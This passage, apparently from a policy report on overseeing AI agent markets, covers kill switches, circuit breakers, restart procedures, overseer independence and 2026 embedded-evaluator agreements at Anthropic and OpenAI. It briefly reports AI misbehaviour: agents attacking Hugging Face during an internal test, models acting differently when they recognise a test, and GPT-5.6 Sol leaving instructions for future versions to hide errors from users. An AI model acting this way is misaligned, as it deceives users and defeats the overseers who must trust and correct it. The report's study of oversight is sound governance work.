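In most cases the overseer should start with the marketplace and the payment service, which can act quickly on a single agent. If the agent moves to another market, the overseer should go to the registry next, or to the hosting company if the agent operates outside all markets. Perez would require firms to maintain a working way to stop agents at each of these points and would give public authorities an emergency power over the infrastructure. A private oversight service has no such power, so it will need contracts with these companies before an emergency.

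### Kill switches and the Knight Capital failure

Financial markets have used automatic controls on fast trading for years. EU Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", meaning they can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, and their monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. A related regulation requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders too.

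The US market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic checks that block orders before they reach the exchange if they exceed pre-set credit or capital limits or look erroneous. The broker must control these checks itself, so customers can't switch them off.

In its 2013 order against the trading firm Knight Capital, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened when such controls were inadequate.

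| Date or time in 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installed new trading software, but a technician missed one of eight servers |
| 1 August, 8:01 | Knight's system began sending staff automatic emails about an error, 97 of them before the market opened |
| 9:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without recognising that earlier ones had already been filled |
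| During the next 45 minutes | Staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made them fail in the same way |
| About 10:15 | Knight stopped the orders, after more than four million trades in 154 stocks |

Knight was trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading, and later paid a $12 million penalty.

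The emails were not designed as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Knight's main tool for monitoring its positions relied entirely on people, who had to remember the limits because the tool didn't display them or send automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. An automatic limit could have stopped the trading before anybody understood the fault. The failed repair is also a reason to stop a system before trying to diagnose it.

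A kill switch would not have undone the trades Knight had already made. The firm still had to sell billions of dollars' worth of unwanted shares, just as a wholesaler would still owe money on contracts its agent signed before being stopped.

### Whether circuit breakers calm markets

A circuit breaker gives people time to think, but traders who expect a halt may rush to trade before it begins. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the rush pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers the halt. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) showed in a mathematical model that a market-wide breaker can raise volatility near the threshold and make a halt more likely.

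In January 2016, China began using a circuit breaker that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule after four days of use. The fall had other causes too, so we can't tell from this case how much the circuit breaker contributed.

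Evidence from ordinary trading is mixed on whether prices speed up as they approach a limit. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found that share prices in Taiwan did so near the upper limit, with weaker evidence for the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit started a short auction instead of blocking trade. After four US market-wide halts in March 2020, a working group that included the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own mechanism, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts.

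A short pause can help even when people have no time to respond. During the flash crash of May 2010, an automatic five-second pause in a major futures contract gave buyers time to return, and the contract's price soon began to recover. But many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges. A halt in one agent market could similarly leave connected markets running.

This evidence comes from shares and futures, where participants can see the price approaching a known limit. Agent markets may trigger pauses using less visible measures, such as the number of new contracts per minute. Hiding the exact trigger, as Tomašev and colleagues recommend, should weaken the magnet effect, although capable agents may learn roughly where it is. Short pauses that end in an orderly reopening seem a better first choice than a long closure.

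### What machines decide and what people decide

In the hypothetical market with two million actions a day, agents take about 23 actions a second. If an alert takes five seconds and an overseer needs two minutes to understand it, almost 2,900 actions happen before the overseer decides anything. Automatic rules must therefore impose the first halt, and people should decide what happens to that halt.

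| Time after the trigger | Who or what acts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Automatic rule | Block new commitments by the affected agents |
| 5 seconds | Automated monitor | Alert an overseer and list the linked deals |
| 2 to 5 minutes | Overseer | Extend, narrow or lift the halt |
| 15 minutes | Senior overseer | Ask other enforcement points to act, if work continues elsewhere |
| 1 hour | Appeal panel | Review any halt of the whole market |

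The overseer's most useful decision is often to narrow a halt. An automatic rule may stop all 50 sellers of data because it can't identify the one responsible. After a few minutes, the overseer may be able to release the 46 that have no connection to the collection agent. The rule should stop slightly too many agents rather than too few, provided that somebody is available to narrow the halt.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

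For some tasks, stopping an agent partway is more dangerous than letting it finish. It may have paid for medicine without arranging delivery, or sold one currency without buying the other. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where cutting the power can release the gas that the shutdown was meant to contain. Machinery standards therefore distinguish an immediate loss of power from a controlled stop.

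Agent markets could require owners to register a safe stopping point for each type of task:

- If nobody has accepted an offer, the agent withdraws it.
- If the buyer has paid but the goods haven't arrived, the payment service holds the money.
- If one half of an exchange is complete, the agent finishes or reverses it under supervision.
- If people depend on the result, as with medicine or wages, a named person takes over.

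An owner might register a "safe" stopping point that lets the agent finish a profitable but harmful deal. The market should therefore approve stopping points in advance, and overseers should be able to order an immediate stop when continuing is clearly worse than stopping. Overseers must also preserve the agent's records before a hosting company erases the machine.

Stopping an agent does not reverse the changes it has already made. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from desalination plants. The plants stay down for days after the agent is switched off, while people still need water. A market that lets agents run essential services needs a backup way to provide those services without agents.

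### A restart procedure

Restarting needs its own criteria, because the pressure to resume grows with every hour of lost trade. Classifying the anomaly, which Tomašev and colleagues require, is only a start. A fuller procedure could have seven steps:

1. An overseer identifies the cause, or a control that blocks the harm even if the cause remains uncertain.
2. Every link in the chain is "stopped", or the market has cut off the links whose state is unknown.
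3. The owners issue new keys and remove the old ones.
4. Owners review waiting tasks and delete those whose price, deadline or permission is out of date.
5. Somebody who did not order the halt approves the restart in writing.
6. The market restarts at 10% of normal volume, with a limit that stops it again automatically.
7. Volume rises in stages if the monitor finds no recurrence and overseers confirm this on a sample.

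The fourth step matters because stale tasks can cause a second incident. If 500 buying agents all resume yesterday's orders in the same second, they may exhaust the stock or trip the circuit breaker again. Releasing the tasks in small batches avoids this.

The rarer the fault, the longer the trial period needs to be. By the earlier rule of thumb for random samples, it takes 3,000 actions without a fault to establish that the fault rate is below one in 1,000. The example market produces that many in about 22 minutes at 10% of normal volume. An automated monitor could check them all, but people would need 300 hours at six minutes per action. If the monitor missed the original fault, a clean result from it means little until someone has corrected it and tested it on the records of the incident.

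### When two overseers or two countries disagree

The collection agent may work in two markets with different overseers. One overseer might want to suspend it for copying a confidential return, while the other wants it to continue because food deliveries depend on its shipping times. A simple rule would let each overseer stop work in their own market but not restart work in the other's. If the agent can't separate the two jobs, the stricter measure could apply for up to four hours while a lead overseer, named in advance, decides. The stricter measure should not apply if stopping the agent would endanger people.

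Coordinating across countries is harder. Perez found that none of the 40 sets of rules fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but no dedicated institution coordinates these orders. In the EU, if the European Commission finds that one country's action against a non-compliant AI system was justified, every member state must restrict the system. The Commission may only propose further measures if a system follows the rules but is still dangerous.

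Outside such arrangements, one country may order a firm to stop an agent while another orders the firm to keep a hospital's supplies moving. The firm should look for an action that satisfies both, such as stopping the agent's work in the first country only. The Anthropic case shows that a firm can divide its service by country only if it has already built the means to do so. If one authority wants data deleted and another wants it kept as evidence, sealing a copy may be an acceptable temporary measure.

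Tomašev and colleagues want common international standards so that misaligned agents have no safe haven. Until those exist, a market can limit conflicts by letting its members hire only agents whose owners and hosting companies also accept the market's stop orders. This rule would exclude the collection agent and probably some honest, cheap suppliers. It would also leave a legal gap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an operator who triggers a halt across many platforms can't be sure of its legal protection, which may make operators hesitate when a fast stop matters most.

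## Who should appoint, pay and dismiss overseers

If the data firm in the olive-oil purchase pays the overseer who is about to put its sales on hold, it can influence the decision without offering a bribe. It can let the contract lapse, take a week to hand over records, or mention that it will soon need a head of compliance. Even an overseer with excellent training and a working stop control may then decide that the evidence isn't quite strong enough to justify a hold.

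### Six decisions behind independence

"Independent" is too vague for a contract. A founder can instead specify who makes each of six decisions, because each one gives whoever makes it some influence over the overseer. The table compares four arrangements in their usual form.

| Decision | The firm's own protected staff | Private body hired by the firm | Private body assigned to the firm and paid from a pooled levy | Public inspectors |
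|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the overseer | The firm | The firm | The market's council or a regulator | A public agency |
| Who pays | The firm, through salary and promotion | The firm, as a client | All members, through a common fund | Taxpayers, or firms through compulsory fees |
| Who controls access to records | The firm, though its staff usually see a lot | The firm, under the contract | The market's rules, with penalties for refusal | The law |
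| Who can edit findings | The overseer's managers, unless a rule forbids it | The client, if it sees drafts or redacts the report | Senior staff of the private body | Senior staff of the agency |
| Who can dismiss | The firm, within legal limits | The firm, by not renewing the contract | The council, for listed reasons | The agency, under public employment rules |
| Where the overseer may work next | Often elsewhere in the same firm | Often at a client | Wherever the contract allows | Wherever the law allows |

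The terms on which overseers are hired and dismissed can matter more to their independence than whether they are public or private. A private body might have a five-year contract that its client can't end early, while a minister might be able to dismiss a public inspector at will.

For a body that the firm hires, the fee for this year's work is usually a smaller temptation than the fees that may follow. Suppose the body makes a profit of €50,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years. If an unwelcome finding creates a 60% chance that the client will leave, reporting it costs the body €150,000 on average. Honesty then pays only if:

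chance of discovery × penalty for hiding the finding > chance of losing the client × future profit from the client

If somebody rechecks one case in five and always spots a hidden finding, the penalty for hiding it must exceed €750,000. Few small oversight bodies could pay that much. When someone else assigns the body and the client can't replace it, the body loses no business by reporting a finding, so a modest penalty is enough.

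### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such changes work comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The system had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could keep the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

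The plants chose and paid their auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, far less than the cost of a proper audit of a typical plant. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have this kind of audit and placed about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

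- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

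Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also ran back-checks at plants under the old rules to compare how truthful the auditors were in each group.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings for airborne particles in the same narrow range | 19% | 14% |

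Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new rules cut false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported far too many plants as just below the limit, meaning between 75% and 100% of it.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the effect, because its size depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules.

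The share of pollution readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts and many of them remained above the limit. These plants also risked the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants less than 50% above it. Minor violations could also continue in an agent market if overseers report them honestly but nobody acts on the reports.

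### What the experiment can and can't credit

The plants under the new rules were chosen at random, so the experiment can measure the effect of the package as a whole. It can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, back-checks and accuracy bonuses, because every plant under the new rules got all four.

The evidence is weaker for two parts of the package, the bonuses and the back-checks. When the bonuses began, at the start of the second year, reported pollution rose sharply at the plants under the new rules compared with the others. But no group had the rest of the package without the bonuses, so another change to the package at the same time could explain the rise. The researchers also found tentative signs that a recent back-check made auditors more accurate at plants under the old rules.

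The results rule out the explanation that the new scheme simply drew auditors who were already more honest. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they hadn't chosen. This suggests that hiring people of good character may not be enough for a founder to rely on.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take higher pay and keep lying. Back-checks are weaker if plants can still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency wins business. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. A founder who copies only the cheapest part shouldn't expect the same result.

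The reform seems to have been worth its cost. The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though both figures rely on strong assumptions. They also observed the scheme for only two years, and the back-checkers might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

An overseer's work is harder to check than a pollution reading, because an engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later but nobody can rerun a deal once the market has changed. A back-check in an agent market would therefore have to be a second review of the original records by someone from another organisation who doesn't know the first overseer's decision. In the staffing example, rechecking 20% of the 2,000 daily cases at six minutes each would take 40 hours a day. The back-checking organisation would need about 13 employees, at an added cost of roughly €1 million a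 year. It would need about three employees to recheck 5%.

A bonus for agreeing with the back-check is also riskier for overseers, who might learn to guess what the second reviewer would say. The service could avoid this by basing bonuses only on cases where the truth later became clear. It should never pay by the number of interventions.

### Reactors, banks, aircraft and company accounts

Other industries mostly rely on a firm's own staff, private bodies that the firm hires, or public inspectors. In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, firms hired their own auditors directly. Public employment removes the conflict of interest this creates, but it hasn't always been enough. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear plant. It selects and pays them, and normally moves them within seven years so that they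 don't become too close to the plant's staff. The plants repay most of the agency's budget through compulsory fees, as in a levy scheme, but can't choose their inspectors.

Even so, the inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not prevent acid from eating a large hole in the reactor's lid, which workers discovered in 2002. The NRC had earlier let the plant delay a shutdown for inspection. The NRC's inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to spare the owner expense, although its chairman disputed this. Rotation can keep inspectors from becoming too close to a plant, but it does not stop senior officials from worrying about the plant's finances.

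Bank supervision offers better statistical evidence. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many US banks on a schedule fixed by law, so researchers can compare their ratings of the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The state examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy. Both groups were public officials applying the same rules, so the difference came from the institutions they worked for. A market operator that employs its own overseers may have a similar weakness, because it earns money when trade continues.

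The most serious warning about letting a firm's own staff oversee it comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. Boeing selected, paid and managed the employees who did this for the 737 MAX, so their careers depended on the company. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US House transportation committee's final report on the 737 MAX, published in 2020, described an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the employees checking designs for the FAA reported undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they complained about it. The survey doesn't prove that outside inspectors would have caught the faulty flight-control software. Congress responded to the crashes in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this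 work, and by making it illegal to interfere with them.

EU law gives a firm's in-house data protection officer unusually strong protection. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the officer reports to the highest level of management, takes no instructions on how to do the job, and can't lawfully be dismissed or penalised for doing it. The officer may have other duties only if they don't create a conflict of interest. An in-house overseer should have at least these protections, but they don't help much against subtler pressure, such as a missed promotion or a budget that never grows. The officer also has no power to stop the firm's work and can only advise.

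After Enron's collapse, reforms left companies paying private firms to audit them but changed who manages those auditors. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, roughly half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted non-audit work and made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. Lead audit partners must hand over to a colleague after five years. A new oversight board inspects audit firms and can fine them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had also supported making companies change audit firms regularly, but Duflo and colleagues note that Congress did not adopt this.

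### What Illinois and California require

US states have begun to write independence rules for people who check AI companies. The most detailed rules are in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the third state to regulate the safety of large AI developers, after California and New York, but the first of the three to require an annual independent audit.

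The Act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework and followed the Act's other rules on managing catastrophic risk.

Under the Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as is usual. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor can still lose next year's contract over an honest report, which is the conflict that corrupted audits in Gujarat. The Act doesn't require random assignment or back-checks, limit how long an auditor may serve, or forbid dismissing one after an unfavorable report.

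The formal rules on access are stronger. The auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer has published with redactions. But the developer may ban copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the material on its premises. These restrictions protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to prove later what the records showed.

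The developer also has some control over which findings the public and the state see. The lead auditor signs the report, which must describe any significant breaches and the auditors' own conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must give its reasons where it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report itself, but the Act lets the developer redact that too. A safer rule would let the developer redact the public copy but have the auditor send the full report directly to the state.

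A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. Developers must also share the state's cost of administering the Act. This pooled levy goes to the agency, but each developer still pays its own auditor.

According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, the state senate's Republican leader complained in May that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Later amendments set out who could do the work, and the enacted text requires proven competence and experience of working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of powerful AI models.

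California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills. One of them, SB 813, creates a role for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems and models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, describes it as a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, taking effect on 1 January. It requires expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies under assessment. Under an earlier version, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, *SB 813*, the agency would designate AI auditors that had demonstrated expertise. An official list lets a public body reject weak assessors in advance, which Illinois does not do. But because the scheme is voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can stay out.

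AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. LegiList's *AB 1405* summarises an earlier version, which restricted audits of a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. That version also barred auditors from retaliating against staff who reported wrongdoing. The final law may word these rules differently, so it is worth checking before registering.

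These laws cover audits and assessments, and none creates an overseer who can put a trade on hold. A founder could still borrow terms from them, especially the Illinois ban on payment by result and its list of what an auditor must disclose. The same questions about pay and dismissal apply to the outside assessors now entering OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Licensed private regulators or public inspectors

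In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

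The argument for private regulators is strongest on expertise and speed. A private regulator can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies, and it can change its monitor or its checks without waiting for a legislature. A public agency may need years to get new powers and may lose its best people as soon as they have learned the work.

Supporters of public inspectors can reply that governments choose how much to pay them and could fund higher salaries through compulsory fees. Inspectors also have powers, such as access to firms outside the market, that a private body can get only through contracts. They answer to an elected government, which matters because an overseer's decisions affect people who never agreed to the market's rules, such as the producer whose secret is for sale.

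The two sides differ most sharply over capture. When firms choose their regulator, a lenient one can win more clients, as lenient auditors could in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark rely on government to prevent this by measuring results. That could work for car crashes, which are hard to hide, but it would work less well for stolen secrets or quiet price-fixing among agents, because a regulator that doesn't look for these will report excellent results even when they occur. Public agencies can also become too sympathetic to an industry, as Davis-Besse and the state bank examiners suggest, but a firm can't switch to a more lenient agency if there is only one.

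The choice therefore depends largely on whether someone outside the private regulator can measure how much harm it misses. Until that is possible, firms should not choose their own overseers. Private bodies can still do the work if a council or public authority assigns them to firms. This arrangement keeps much of their advantage in pay and speed.

A private body paid from a levy is probably the best of the four arrangements for a founder with no law to rely on. In the example market, overseers, trainees and back-checks would cost about €7.2 million a year, or roughly one cent per action or €720 per agent. The case for inspectors with legal powers becomes much stronger if the market becomes too important for firms to avoid, or if its failures could endanger the public.

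### Retaliation, later jobs and capture of the overseers' own body

Rules against retaliation often protect too few people or too few kinds of complaint. The Illinois Act forbids AI developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, but only if those employees manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and tell whoever made the report, every month, what they have done about it. The outside auditor isn't the developer's employee, so these protections don't apply to the auditor's contract.

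Overseers should be protected from dismissal for any finding they make in good faith under the market's rules, because narrower wording can defeat an overseer's claim. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said that her managers dismissed her in 2012 because she would not change a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this. A federal court rejected her claim because the guidance she accused Goldman of ignoring was not a law or regulation, so it did not decide who was right.

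An oversight service could allow dismissal only for reasons on a fixed list, and let an outside panel review each dismissal. If a dismissal comes within a year of a disputed intervention, the service should have to prove that the two are unconnected. Less visible penalties, such as moving an overseer to permanent night shifts, also need attention.

A cooling-off period, during which overseers may not work for a firm they supervised, limits the influence of a future job offer. US law imposes a one-year period on senior bank examiners who have recently spent at least two months in that role at a particular bank. Congress added the rule in 2004, after Riggs Bank hired its former lead examiner. The evidence that the prospect of such jobs makes examiners lenient is mixed. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that it explained why state examiners were more lenient than federal ones.

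The risk of leaks is a more concrete reason for a cooling-off period. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, partly because it had used confidential lists of the audits its regulator planned to inspect. Former employees of the regulator had helped it get the lists. Overseers know what triggers an intervention, and that information could be at least as valuable as those lists to the companies they oversee.

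A long ban may deter good candidates, so the service should compensate overseers for it. Half pay for six months would cost about €20,000 per person, counting overheads, or about €160,000 a year for the eight overseers who leave the example service annually. The service should also change the secret triggers whenever someone who knows them leaves.

Capture can also happen higher up, through the council that sets the budget. If one member accounts for 40% of trade and pays 40% of the levy, it could get its way by threatening to leave, because its departure would cost the service about €2.9 million a year. Members should therefore owe the levy for a year after they give notice, and the service should keep a reserve. Votes on the council should not depend on how much a member pays, and the council should not be able to change the overseers' budget during an investigation.

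A dominant firm that controls the council could also defeat the layered defence that Tomašev and colleagues propose, by weakening the market's rules, its monitor and its overseers all at once. Giving the back-checks to a separate organisation with its own budget reduces this risk. A shared queue inside the service also helps, because a firm can't cultivate an overseer if it doesn't know who will get its next case.

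### A test of independence

Arrangements for appointing, paying and dismissing overseers are easier to judge by how they would handle a hard case than by their stated aims. Suppose an overseer suspends the agents of the market's largest firm in good faith and turns out to be wrong. The table lists what should happen next and applies the same questions to the auditors in the Illinois Act.

| Question | A passing answer | Illinois auditors |
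|---|---|---|
| Can the firm choose who handles its next case? | No, someone else assigns the overseer | Fail: the developer chooses |
| Can it reduce the overseer's income? | No, the pay comes from a fund it can't cut | Partial: pay can't depend on the result, but the contract may end |
| Can it withhold or delay records? | No, and refusal brings an automatic penalty | Partial: the auditor has a right to records, under the developer's security rules |
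| Can it change the report before the authority sees it? | No, it can only add a reply | Fail: the state receives a redacted copy |
| Can it have the overseer removed? | No, an outside panel decides, on listed grounds | Fail: the Act gives no protection |
| Can it hire the overseer next month? | No, a paid cooling-off period applies | Fail: the Act has no such period |
| Will an outsider recheck the overseer's work? | Yes, on a random sample | Fail: the Act requires no back-check |

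Answers about who appoints, pays and dismisses overseers should come from contracts, budgets and the record of past disputes, because almost every oversight body calls itself independent. If a firm can both choose and remove its overseer, the arrangement fails regardless of the other answers, because the firm can keep replacing overseers until it finds one who agrees with it.

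## Embedded evaluators at AI companies in 2026

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access to some internal systems. These agreements are the closest thing to a real trial of putting independent people inside AI firms. The evaluators assess models and safety practices and report their findings, but none of the terms described below gives them an overseer's most important power, which is to pause training, hold a release or stop an agent.

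The strongest option Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has under the terms of its pilot with OpenAI is to complain to someone senior. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce saw an agent attacking another company, it could warn OpenAI, but OpenAI would decide whether to stop the agent.

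### From a pledge to signed agreements

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. The paper is slightly promotional, since Apollo wants to do this work, but the attack did come from agents in an internal test.

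In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI development, and committed his own company to them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Altman spoke of "employee-like access", and critics have since held OpenAI to that phrase.

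Six days later, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The forum is a group of organisations that evaluate AI. Its letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. The company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them and doesn't make payment depend on their findings. They control what their reports say and disclose conflicts of interest.
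2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where their conclusions differ.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company can redact their reports only through a time-limited process, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
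4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering findings, for example with a lawsuit, and evaluators can count on their funding even then.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one talks with staff. The only exceptions protect sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The letter cites the forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of turning such conditions into fixed terms, and links to early uses of it by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

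OpenAI published its own preferences for safety assessments on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they consist of four areas to assess and seven principles, one of which gives a company time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, much stronger pledge.

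Anthropic was the first AI company to embed evaluators, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The negotiations had been difficult because Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, fearing leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic became more flexible shortly before the announcement.

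Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

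OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Coverage of the two companies' arrangements mentions no similar team at Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI.

### What each team may see and publish

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives each organisation a different task. Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or on their successors. This is a practical concern for OpenAI because, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company found that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun during training to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors from users.

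METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will use its tools to monitor and debug training.

The table draws on press reports and these announcements, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Three of the press reports fill gaps. Mother Jones covers staff contact at Transluce and the vaguer terms for METR and Goodfire. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* covers redaction, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* covers Anthropic's rule on funding.

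| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Six people |
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Systems seen | Selected models, including unfinished versions; relevant code, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; their raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | "Deep access" to models and systems, not defined further | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
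| Staff contact | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Unclear | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Anthropic encourages staff to share information |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information | Confidential information | Narrow, predefined categories |
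| Publication | Two reports | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Findings after redaction | Findings as the work goes on | Reports that Anthropic can't veto |
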